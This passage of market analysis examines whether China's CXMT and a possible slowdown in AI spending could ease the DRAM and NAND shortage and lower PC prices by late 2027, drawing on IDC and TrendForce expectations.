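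There is some reason to expect that. CXMT cannot yet make HBM in volume. Only 20–30% of its newest HBM chips are usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Acer, HP and Asus already use its ordinary DRAM in some products. But CXMT is also moving into server memory, and the Shanghai factory will include HBM lines.

CXMT isn't selling cheaply so far either. Its gross margin on its main business was almost 85% in the first half of 2026, close to Micron's margin on PC and phone memory. CXMT has no need to undercut its rivals as long as it can sell everything it makes at the market price. It expected supply to stay tight through the second half of 2026, according to International Business Times' *CXMT Shares Slip 1.4% as China's DRAM Champion Eyes $5.2 Billion Expansion*.

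Access to equipment may limit CXMT's growth more than money does. Export controls keep Chinese makers from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. But CXMT says its newest process yields at least 50% more chips per wafer than the last one, so its output could grow faster than its wafer count.

IDC doubted in February that Chinese suppliers would meaningfully offset the shortage. For 2027, IDC still seems more likely than not to be right, because the largest new factory will only be starting up. But even if the shortage continues, slightly lower PC prices in late 2027 would be enough for Chen's forecast to hold, and cheaper NAND and some extra Chinese DRAM could lower prices that much.

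### If AI spending slowed

IDC assumes that AI spending will not collapse in the near term. It thinks PC sales would not rebound even if AI cooled off, because AI customers have already committed to about half of memory makers' capacity (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

That is plausible for a mild slowdown. A cloud company that has to pay for memory whether or not it takes delivery will usually take it, so little of that memory would reach PC makers. If one group of customers cuts back, another may also buy more. Chinese cloud companies have reduced some of their additional orders for server DRAM for 2027, and North American companies have made up the difference.

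Relief could come sooner, judging by the NAND market. Chinese cloud companies have also cut their planned purchases of data-centre SSDs, because they have too many in stock and cannot get enough GPUs to expand. This time the cuts reportedly exceed the extra North American orders, and TrendForce expects prices to start falling within months. That is partly because supply is growing and PCs and phones have smaller drives. Still, it seems that a moderate drop in data-centre orders can start a fall in memory prices even while long-term agreements are in force.

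A deep slump would affect DRAM more, because wafers no longer needed for HBM could make about three times as much DDR5. Makers would need time to switch, and PC vendors and shops would first have to use up the memory and sell the machines they had bought at high prices. PCs would therefore probably become cheaper some months after memory did.

Cheaper memory would not guarantee more PC sales, either. If the slump damaged the wider economy, households and companies might put off buying PCs. Memory makers would probably also postpone new factories, as they did after the last slump, when Micron lost billions of dollars in 2023. PC makers could then have cheap memory for a year or two but face another shortage when demand returned.
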